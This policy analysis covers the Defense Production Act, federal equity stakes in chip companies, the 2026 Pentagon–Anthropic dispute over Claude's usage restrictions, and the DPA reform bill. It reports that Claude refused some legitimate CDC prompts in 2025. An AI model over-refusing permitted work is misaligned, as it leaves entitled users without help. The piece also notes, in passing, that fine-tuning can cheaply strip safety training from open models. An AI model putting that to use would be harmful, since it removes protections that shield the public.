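In *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF objects that Congress created the grants to offset the higher cost of making chips in America. A government profit on the shares does not answer this objection. A company that gives the government a dollar of shares for each dollar of grant, as USA Rare Earth did, has sold shares, and its factory still costs more than one in Asia. Such a deal can help a company that cannot raise money elsewhere, but it does much less to persuade a healthy one to build in the United States.

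Critics also object to the pressure. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, said that Congress never intended the government to take a large stake in Intel. PBS reported worries that such deals would encourage "pay for play". Shapiro lent some support to that worry when he told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The Commerce Department decides which AI chips Nvidia may export, and Nvidia is the kind of customer Intel's factories need. Because the department owns a tenth of Intel, it has a financial reason to tie Nvidia's export approvals to its business with Intel, though it may never do so.

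The administration's choice of companies raises similar doubts. Pat Gelsinger, the executive chairman of xLight, ran Intel until December 2024 (Bloomberg Government's *US to Take $150 Million Stake in Chip Startup Led by Gelsinger* (2025)). The choice of xLight may reflect his expertise, but outsiders cannot easily judge while the terms stay secret.

### Pentagon stakes and the Senate's response

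The Pentagon had already used DPA money to buy shares. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, in return for preferred shares and a warrant that together could give it about 15 percent of the company. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output for ten years and promised to ensure that all the magnets from a planned factory would be sold.

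This deal went further than Intel's because the Pentagon provided new money and took on long-term obligations. Without them, Chinese producers could push prices down until the mine failed. The purchase commitments fit section 303 of the DPA well, but the shares fit it less well, since the section does not mention them. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary calls the move from grants and loans to shareholding under the DPA and the CHIPS Act "potentially illegal" and criticizes the administration for disclosing few details of the deals.

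Congress has started to respond. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, a board to oversee them and mandatory briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). H.R. 7688, the House bill to reform the DPA, also includes provisions on equity. Rules for Pentagon investments would not cover the Intel stake, which the Commerce Department holds.

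### Ownership as leverage over AI

Commerce cannot use its Intel shares to demand better security or information about who buys AI chips. The government has no board seat and no "governance or information rights", as AEI, a free-market think tank, pointed out. It must vote with the directors on almost everything, and none of the exceptions concerns security. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, which is how Paisner obtained internal board documents. Even if Commerce kept that right, Intel's records would show little about how its customers train their models.

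The original grant gave Commerce more power over Intel than the shares do. In early August 2025, Commerce still held $5.7 billion that it could withhold until Intel met its milestones, and it could use amendments to the agreement to bargain for new terms. Commerce has since paid that money. It also gave up the progress reports, so it has less contractual right to information about Intel's factories than it had before it became a major shareholder. Losing profit sharing matters less, because Commerce never expected to collect much from it.

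The administration may still have considerable informal influence. Tan would presumably listen if Lutnick asked for tighter security at a factory. But that influence comes from the President's willingness to attack a company in public and from Commerce's other powers, both of which the administration had before it owned any shares. Owning shares also gives the government a new reason to be lenient with Intel, since expensive security measures could lower the value of its stake.

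The stakes also give the government little influence over frontier AI. They do not include TSMC, the main maker of advanced AI chips, and none of the companies in the table above is a leading developer of frontier models, though SandboxAQ uses AI in its research.

A share purchase could include safety or security terms if officials wrote them into the agreement. The government did something similar in June 2025, when it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds in return for a single "golden share." That share lets it veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters abroad, which gives it more control over a company's conduct than 433 million shares that must vote with the board. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto moving model weights abroad or give it a right to security audits, but the company would have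 to want something from the government badly enough to agree.

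## The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I of the DPA to make Anthropic give it a say in how the company's AI could be used. The government had not gained any such say over AI models through its CHIPS Act awards or its shareholdings.

### Two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version Anthropic trains for national security customers. Anthropic allowed these customers some uses it forbids to the public, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used its models, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern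 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with these restrictions in place.

That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

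Anthropic's chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, though he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

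The Pentagon mainly argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military does. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would have a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic suggesting in December that the Pentagon call for permission whenever it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

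Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, strongly criticize what the Pentagon did next, but they accept that it had a real argument about reliability. A vendor that can restrict a product's use during a military operation creates a single point of failure, and having to call a company in the middle of an attack would be unworkable. But the ordinary response would have been to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

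### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead invoke the DPA to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, while requiring Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He never issued an order under the DPA.

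OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, and said that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the restrictions were comparable, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI's published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because they refer to laws and policies that the government can change.

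The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
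| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also held that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was mostly arguing that it could not trust the company.

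The Washington court was more deferential. Its majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" may partly explain why the courts disagreed. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November that the court probably would.

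Neither court decided whether Hegseth could have used the DPA. The answer depends on what he would have ordered Anthropic to do, and reports at the time described several different demands.

### Priority access to the existing product

The Pentagon's simplest demand would be faster access to what Anthropic already sells. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, a rated order would make it serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Rozenshtein calls this power well established and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services.

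Anthropic would have little basis for refusing such an order. It could refuse if the Pentagon would not meet Anthropic's regular terms of sale, which include the usage restrictions. The Pentagon would therefore get Claude sooner but with the restrictions still attached, so the order would not settle the dispute.

A rated order could still help the Pentagon get new models quickly by giving Anthropic a firm delivery date. Hegseth's January memorandum set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

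### The same model without usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the contract would change. The facts in the California case support that argument, since the restrictions had no effect on how the model worked.

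The government could also rely on the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation power. On this reading, the President could make Anthropic supply Claude to the military on the condition that the company imposed no restrictions beyond those in the law.

Anthropic would probably reply that its usage restrictions are part of the service and that it does not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Two of the grounds for refusal in Commerce's regulations would help it. One concerns a seller's "regularly established terms", and the other concerns items the firm does not supply.

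The first ground seems stronger. The government could point out that Anthropic has no single set of terms, since it gives national security customers more freedom than the public. But the Pentagon bought Claude on terms that included the two disputed restrictions from the start, so it would be hard to argue that those restrictions were not regularly established.

However, Commerce can override both grounds, so Anthropic could not rely on the regulations alone. Grantham-Philips quotes two lawyers on what might happen next. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the government might try to overrule a refusal, which would send the dispute to court. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator expected the government to lose, because the plan seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law". He said nobody had ever used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service.

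Rozenshtein considers the case closer. He quotes Bullock as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. He may slightly overstate the government's case, because allocating something usually means deciding who gets it and how much. The words "upon such conditions" could refer only to conditions on that distribution, such as a rule that a hospital must use its ventilators for the sickest patients. They do not obviously let the President rewrite a supplier's contract.

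Commerce's regulations also treat allocation as a last resort. Claude was not in short supply, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The administration could change the regulations, but it would still have to persuade a court that Congress had authorised such a broad power. Its best argument would be that the military was asking for a product it already had, for its own use, in the field the Act was written for.

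Even if the Pentagon had won the argument, it might not have gotten everything it wanted, because a model can refuse a request that the contract allows. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other partners to fix the problem. The military would need a different model if it met similar refusals and Anthropic would not help.

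### A model retrained without its safeguards

Some officials apparently had this in mind. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026) cites an Axios report in which a senior defense official said the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt its model "without any safeguards".

The government's best textual argument would start with the DPA's definition of "services", which covers any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development of a "critical technology item". The President could designate frontier AI as a critical technology, treat Claude as an item that uses it, and call the retraining a service. He could then claim the power to require that service under Title I.

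Rozenshtein mentions the definition but doubts that courts would accept the argument. The definition establishes what a service is, but not whether a company must perform one it has never offered. Anthropic could again cite the exception for services a firm does not perform, along with Baker's doubts about forcing companies to supply new products.

The government can reasonably reply that Anthropic already trains special models for national security customers. A mill that rolls steel plate for ships could hardly refuse an order just because the Navy wanted a different thickness, although it could refuse to build engines. A court would have to decide whether removing Claude's safeguards would modify an existing product or create a different one.

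Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that Claude without its safeguards would be a fundamentally different product, because not all safeguards are filters added to a finished model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, which affects how it reasons as well as what it refuses to do. The California court's account of the technology gives some support to this view. According to the court, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.

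Lee and colleagues may overstate how much would have to change. Researchers have removed much of the safety training from openly available models with brief, cheap fine-tuning, and the models kept most of their abilities. But a model that still scores well on ordinary tests could behave unpredictably when choosing targets, so the Pentagon would need to test it thoroughly. Anthropic's staff might also refuse the work, and Title I does not cover employment contracts.

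Commentators generally see a demand to retrain the model as the weakest of the possible demands. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under different contract terms does, and that the major questions doctrine would make the government's case harder. Dodge said that nobody had used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

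### The Apple cases

Rozenshtein says the closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on an attacker's phone. Apple objected that this was an unreasonable burden and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on the objections.

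In a drug case in Brooklyn, a magistrate judge rejected a similar request, concluding that the government wanted the court to give it "authority that Congress chose not to confer". But that phone ran an older version of Apple's software, and Apple could already extract its data without writing new code. The ruling shows that a judge may refuse to compel even fairly easy assistance. It did not settle whether the government can make a company build a less secure version of its product, and the San Bernardino case ended without an answer to that question.

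The DPA is also a stronger basis for an order than the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in courts' powers, because Congress wrote the DPA to let the President compel companies. Rozenshtein nevertheless thinks a court might hesitate to force a company to build something so contrary to its product.

### Whether retraining is compelled speech

Anthropic could also argue that an order to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment. The company chooses the principles it trains Claude to follow, and those principles affect what Claude writes. If these choices are editorial decisions, an order to remove the safeguards would force Anthropic to express values it rejects.

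The most relevant Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderated posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final decision on the laws.

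The majority left open whether the same protection applies to an algorithmic feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human had made an expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts without defining the term. Anthropic has a better argument than that platform would, because its staff write detailed principles and check whether the model follows them. But nobody writes or approves each answer in advance.

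The argument also depends on what the model is doing. Refusing to write propaganda looks like an editorial choice, while declining to steer a drone looks more like a limit on how a machine operates, even if the instruction passes through a language model. The two disputed restrictions concern surveillance and weapons, so much of the output might be analysis or commands that the public would never read.

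The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that pressed law schools to admit military recruiters. The schools opposed the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court thought students would not mistake the recruiters' presence for the schools' approval. Similarly, few people would assume that Anthropic endorsed everything the Pentagon did with a model it had been ordered to supply. Anthropic could answer that admitting recruiters is much less intrusive than rewriting the principles behind its main product.

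Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. Judge Lin's First Amendment ruling does not resolve it, because she protected what Anthropic and Amodei had said about the dispute but did not decide whether training a model is speech. A compelled-speech claim would be even weaker if the Pentagon wanted only to remove the usage restrictions, since Anthropic would not have to change anything Claude was trained to say.

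### Why a threat can work without an order

Baker had already pointed out that a power the government only may have can still give it enough leverage. Even a company that expects to win in court has to consider what it would lose during the case. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and many of its corporate customers also worked for the military. A public fight with the Pentagon could frighten investors and customers well before a judge ruled.

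The other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. This left Anthropic isolated, and Dodge thought the administration was counting on such pressures to make the company give in.

The threat did not work on Anthropic, and it later hurt the government in court, where Judge Lin cited it as evidence that officials did not really see the company as a likely saboteur. It also drew political opposition. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned Hegseth that using the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law.

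### What a company could do about an order

A company that received a rated order would first check whether it was valid and who had signed it, because only Commerce can override the grounds for refusal. If Hegseth had placed an ordinary DO order on the day he met Amodei, Anthropic would have had the usual 15 working days to answer, until 17 March, rather than the three days he gave it.

If the company thought one of the exceptions applied, it could reject the order and explain why. Refusing would be risky if Commerce disagreed, since a willful violation of Title I is a crime. Rozenshtein reports Bullock's view that the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

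Complying under protest would be safer if the Pentagon demanded a retrained model than if it demanded an end to the usage restrictions. Retraining and testing a model takes time, so a court could probably consider the case before Anthropic delivered anything. Dropping the restrictions would take effect at once, because the Pentagon already had the model. If it then used Claude for mass surveillance, a later victory in court would not undo the harm. Anthropic would need a very quick ruling, and judges may be reluctant to give one during a war. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

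### An essential supplier that is also a risk

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Within a few days the administration went from threatening to seize access to Claude to declaring, in Trump's words, "We don't need it, we don't want it", a reversal that Endrias and Rozenshtein call "DPA whiplash".

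The two positions are not strictly incompatible. A country can depend on a supplier it does not trust, and an interruption becomes more dangerous as that dependence grows. The Pentagon could consistently have argued that it wanted Claude on terms it controlled and that, if it could not get them, it should stop relying on Anthropic before the company let it down in a crisis.

That argument supports finding another supplier much more than it supports the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models. If Hegseth had believed that claim, he would have had little reason to demand more access to Claude, or to keep using it for another six months. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The administration later discussed how to use Anthropic's Mythos model while defending the designation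 in court.

A formal DPA order would have made the contradiction worse, which is why an administration can threaten both measures at once more easily than it can carry them out. To issue the order, officials would have had to determine in writing that the programme using Claude was necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Anthropic could then have cited that determination in its challenge to the designation.

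### Using the power to require safeguards

The Pentagon wanted to remove restrictions, but a future President might want to use Title I to impose them, for example by requiring every frontier model to refuse to help design biological weapons.

The government could start by placing a rated order, for its own use, for a version of a model with stronger safeguards, although a developer that did not sell such a version could refuse on the same grounds as Anthropic. The order also would not affect the models the developer sold to other customers.

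To reach those, the President would have to rely on the allocation power. He could argue that the phrase "upon such conditions" lets him forbid developers to offer a model to anyone without the required safeguards. Hegseth could have used the same phrase against Anthropic's restrictions, and a court that read it broadly enough to allow one order would find it hard to reject the other. Using the DPA to require safeguards would therefore also give the next President a way to weaken them.

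Title I probably suits a general safety requirement even less than it suited the Pentagon's purpose. Hegseth wanted a product for the military's own use, whereas such a requirement would regulate sales between private companies and their customers. The scarcity finding required for civilian markets could be another obstacle, since a model can be dangerous without being scarce. In its 2024 study, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

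Developers could also use *Moody* to challenge compulsory safeguards. The government has a very strong interest in keeping instructions for biological weapons away from the public, so it could defend a safeguard that did this much more easily than a rule that made models avoid certain political opinions.

The allocation power would be more useful in a shortage of computing power. If the military and private developers were competing for scarce chips during a war, Commerce could decide who got them and require recipients to protect their data centres against theft. Those conditions would fit the ordinary meaning of allocation because they would apply to the distribution of a scarce resource. Commerce would still have trouble justifying conditions on a model's outputs unless it could connect them to the reason for rationing the chips.

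Lee and colleagues point out that forcing a company to remove its safeguards is itself a form of AI regulation, even when an administration that favours deregulation does it. The Pentagon does not need the DPA to set standards for the AI it buys. It could use its ordinary contracts to require tests or human control over weapons, as Hegseth used them to require "any lawful use".

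## The statute's expiry date and the 2026 reform bill

Congress has renewed the DPA's expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The last three extensions added only months, so an agency that based a long-term AI programme on the Act would have to plan for its expiry.

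### The lapse of 2025 and the extensions since

The DPA lapsed on 30 September 2025, when the last long extension, which Congress had passed in 2018, ended. Congress had not agreed on a budget either, and much of the government shut down the next day. The DPA's lapse got less publicity than the expiry of two research programmes for small businesses, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's alert for government contractors. About six weeks later, Congress reopened the government and revived the Act with *Public Law 119-37* (2025).

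| New expiry date | Law that set it | When it became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January 2026 | Stopgap funding law | 12 November 2025 |
| 30 September 2026 | Annual defense authorisation act | December 2025 |
| 11 December 2026 | Stopgap funding law | 2 September 2026 |

The December date comes from a one-sentence amendment that changed nothing else in the Act, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the funding law was signed.

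As the new deadline approached, Congress again had no budget. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported in late November that another stopgap was most likely. Senate leaders wanted to combine it with the annual defense bill and several other measures, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). On 8 December, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed funding the government until 19 March 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a similar text the same day, along with extensions of various expiring laws. Unless the final package renews the DPA, most of the Act will lapse at the end of 11 December.

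Short extensions give members of Congress time to negotiate changes to the Act. But they make it harder for an agency to hire staff and build a reporting system, and they give companies a reason to wait and see whether a demand will outlast the next deadline.

### What stops and what continues

During a lapse, agencies cannot rate new contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. They also cannot make new Title III awards, and they lose at least part of their power to demand information under section 705. Four provisions are exempt from the sunset:

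- section 104, which bars wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress approves them
- section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying an order
- section 708, on voluntary agreements
- section 721, under which the government reviews foreign investments for security risks

Existing commitments also continue, because the sunset clause protects "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" that the government entered into before the lapse. A factory with a rated contract must keep giving it priority, and a company with a Title III purchase commitment can still collect its money. An award still under negotiation is not protected. The Energy Department was still choosing recipients for its refinery money in late October, so any contract it had not signed by 11 December could be delayed.

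Haynes Boone thinks that during a lapse, agencies can arguably place new rated orders under existing contracts that let the government order varying quantities over time. If the Pentagon had a rated contract of this kind for cloud computing, it might be able to keep ordering. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal 2018 and 2024, so a large share of defense work could continue this way, at least for a while.

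The armed forces also have powers outside the Defense Production Act. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to get military orders filled first. One was the Selective Service Act, which allows compulsory orders for military goods. It would cover missiles fairly easily, but it would be a poor basis for ordering access to a commercial AI model, which is more like a service and has mostly civilian customers.

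### An AI reporting rule during a lapse

If the Commerce Department had put its 2024 proposal for quarterly AI reports into effect, one of the four annual deadlines, 15 October, would have fallen two weeks into the 2025 lapse.

A developer that decided in August to start a 29-day training run on 1 October would not have listed it in its July report. It would normally have disclosed the run on 15 October, but could have argued that it no longer had a duty to report. The run would have ended before Congress revived the Act. Unless Commerce sent a special survey, it might not have learned about the run until the next report on 15 January, about 11 weeks after training finished.

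The government could have relied on section 705's two-year extension, which conflicts with the sunset clause. A court could reconcile the provisions by treating the two years as time to settle matters from before the lapse, such as whether a company had filled its rated orders. Under that reading, the extension would probably not cover a training run that began after the lapse.

The protection for existing obligations would not help Commerce much either, because it covers obligations a company enters into, such as contracts, and not regulations the government imposes. If a developer had promised the same reports in a Title III contract, that promise would survive the lapse. But a separate federal statute preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expires, so a developer that had ignored its July deadline could still face prosecution.

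Many developers would probably keep reporting through a six-week gap because they would expect to deal with Commerce again afterwards. A developer with something to hide would have more reason to use the gap, and it would know the date of each possible gap at least as early as the government.

### The DPA Modernization Act

The main proposal to end the short extensions is H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act until 30 September 2031 and revise much of it. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with Joyce Beatty, an Ohio Democrat, and three other members, according to GovInfo's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, gives the date as 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Davidson's subcommittee had heard Levin testify in June 2025 about renewing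 the Act. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 and reported it on 15 April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings before section 303 spending | The President makes them | A member of the Defense Production Act Committee makes them |
| Manager of the DPA Fund | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of the Treasury |
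| Support that requires notice to Congress | Above $50 million | Above $100 million |
| Larger section 303 projects | Need an act of Congress | Need only notice |
| Waiver of findings and notice in an emergency | Allowed | Abolished |
| Unspent money the Fund can carry over | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Maximum fine for defying an order or survey | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials, in 2009 to coordinate the government's use of the Act. It has never had much influence. Congress told the President to appoint an executive director, but no President did, and Congress eventually dropped the requirement. The bill would give the job to the director of the White House budget office and make the committee central to Title III.

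Under these changes, the government could use Title III to fund the hypothetical $400 million secure data centre without a vote of Congress or a 30-day wait. But it could no longer skip the findings, as Trump did in his April energy determinations. An official would have to explain why industry could not supply the product in time. That official would still work for the President, so the new procedure might produce better explanations without changing many decisions.

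The bill would also regulate shareholdings bought with DPA money. The government could not hold 15 percent or more of a company through such a purchase, and it could buy shares only if the company could not raise equity privately on reasonable terms. Officials would have to send Congress the documents within ten days and sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. The Pentagon's agreement with MP Materials could give the Pentagon about 15 percent of the company, which is close to the limit. The bill would not affect the Intel stake because it came from CHIPS Act money.

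Another provision would bar Title III support for any company in which the President, the Vice President, a committee member or one of their close relatives held at least 20 percent of a class of shares. That would address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not campaign donations or smaller holdings.

The bill lists AI among the subjects of a new subcommittee on emerging technology, which would study how technologies affect the national defense and how agencies could use them. The subcommittee would have no power over developers. The bill would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, a change that critics such as Grabow will probably dislike.

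### How much the emergency condition would restrain a President

The bill's best-known limit is on Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the President use priority orders only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That would be a large change, because agencies now put priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of routine defense contracts a year without any emergency.

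The bill as worded seems to do much less. Davidson offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This version puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), which restricts only the control of civilian markets. An ordinary rated order for missiles or software would still not require an emergency.

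Even where the condition applies, a President could usually meet it. In recent years, about 50 national emergencies have been in force at a time, most of them as a basis for sanctions. Each lasts a year, but the President can renew it indefinitely. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the President can veto the resolution. The bill does not require the emergency to be recent, and a President could declare a new one if no existing emergency were suitable.

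The bill requires the powers to "address" the emergency, so a President could not cite just any declaration. An emergency declared to impose sanctions on a small country would not justify rationing AI chips. But one of the emergencies that Presidents have repeatedly renewed concerns malicious cyber activity from abroad, and officials could plausibly connect it to many orders about AI. The bill's time limit might restrain a President more. Controls on a civilian market could last at most a year, plus up to 180 days if the President personally told Congress that the extension was essential.

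### The bill applied to an AI reporting order

The emergency condition would not affect compulsory reports, which fall under Title VII. The bill would narrow section 705 by deleting the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so that the information would have to be "necessary". An industry study could collect only information "essential" to it.

The bill would delete the words that, since *Loper Bright*, have been the government's best argument for judicial deference. Without them, a court would decide more independently whether Commerce needed each answer.

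Commerce could still make a good case for asking about the number of AI chips in a cluster or the protection of model weights, because it cannot assess the industry's capacity or security without those facts. It would have more trouble defending the open-ended category on safety and reliability in its 2024 proposal. Quarterly reports would also need a stronger justification than a single survey, though Commerce could argue that frontier models change so quickly that a year-old survey is nearly useless.

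The bill would bar the government from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. This might limit questions about individual employees with access to model weights, but a developer could still report how many employees have access and how it screens them. Even the higher fine would make little difference to a large developer.

Davidson's June version would also require anyone challenging an action under the Act to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic has fared worse than it did in California. A single court would produce consistent rulings on the Act. But appeals courts mostly work from written records and rarely hear witnesses, so a developer would find it harder to prove that officials had used a survey to punish it.

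### The bill applied to an order to an AI developer

The bill would not have settled the dispute over what the Pentagon could demand from Anthropic. It deletes "or appropriate" from Title I as well, so the President would have to consider an order necessary for the national defense. But it keeps the phrase "upon such conditions", the basis for the government's best argument for removing a supplier's usage restrictions. It also does not specify whether a company must make a product it has never sold, the question Baker wanted Congress to answer.

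If courts applied the emergency condition to every Title I order, Hegseth would have needed to cite an emergency. He could have cited the one concerning Iran, which has been in force since 1979, and argued that the military needed Claude without restrictions to deal with it. The United States went to war with Iran four days after his ultimatum.

One provision might even weaken a developer's position by letting agencies with Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. The exceptions that would have helped Anthropic most exist only in Commerce's regulations. Commerce can already override them, but the bill would give it clearer authority from Congress to do so. The provision's definition of critical technologies comes from the law on foreign investment and mostly covers items under export controls, so a frontier model might qualify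 only while Commerce was controlling its export.

An order requiring safeguards on every AI model would face more obstacles. If a court treated it as controlling a civilian market, the President would have to show scarcity and an emergency, and the order would expire within 18 months. But section 101(b) would continue to mention only a "material", so the government could still argue that access to a model is a service and that none of these limits apply.

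### The defense bill

Congress renewed the DPA through the annual defense bill in 2018 and 2025, so it made sense for Davidson to try to add his reforms to this year's bill. The House and Senate each released a version on 8 December, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including separate ones for water projects and forests but none for the DPA. Davidson's reforms could still be in the bill, since he had proposed them as a subtitle within a larger title, not as a separate division.

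The Senate panel's proposals on Pentagon shareholdings, which Williams reported in June, overlap with the limits in H.R. 7688. Congress could adopt those limits without Davidson's changes to Title I or section 705. It could also renew the Act for a few more months and leave all these questions to the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 would remain available even if Congress let the rest of the Act lapse. Competitors that share plans or divide up work risk violating antitrust law, which can lead to criminal charges or damages of three times a customer's losses. A voluntary agreement under Section 708 gives them a defence, provided the government organises and supervises their cooperation.

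Before the government consults companies, the President or an official acting for him must find that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense ...". A Senate-confirmed official can then consult companies, with the Attorney General's approval. Government officials chair the meetings where companies develop an agreement, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission attend. The government normally gives public notice of the meetings and keeps a transcript.

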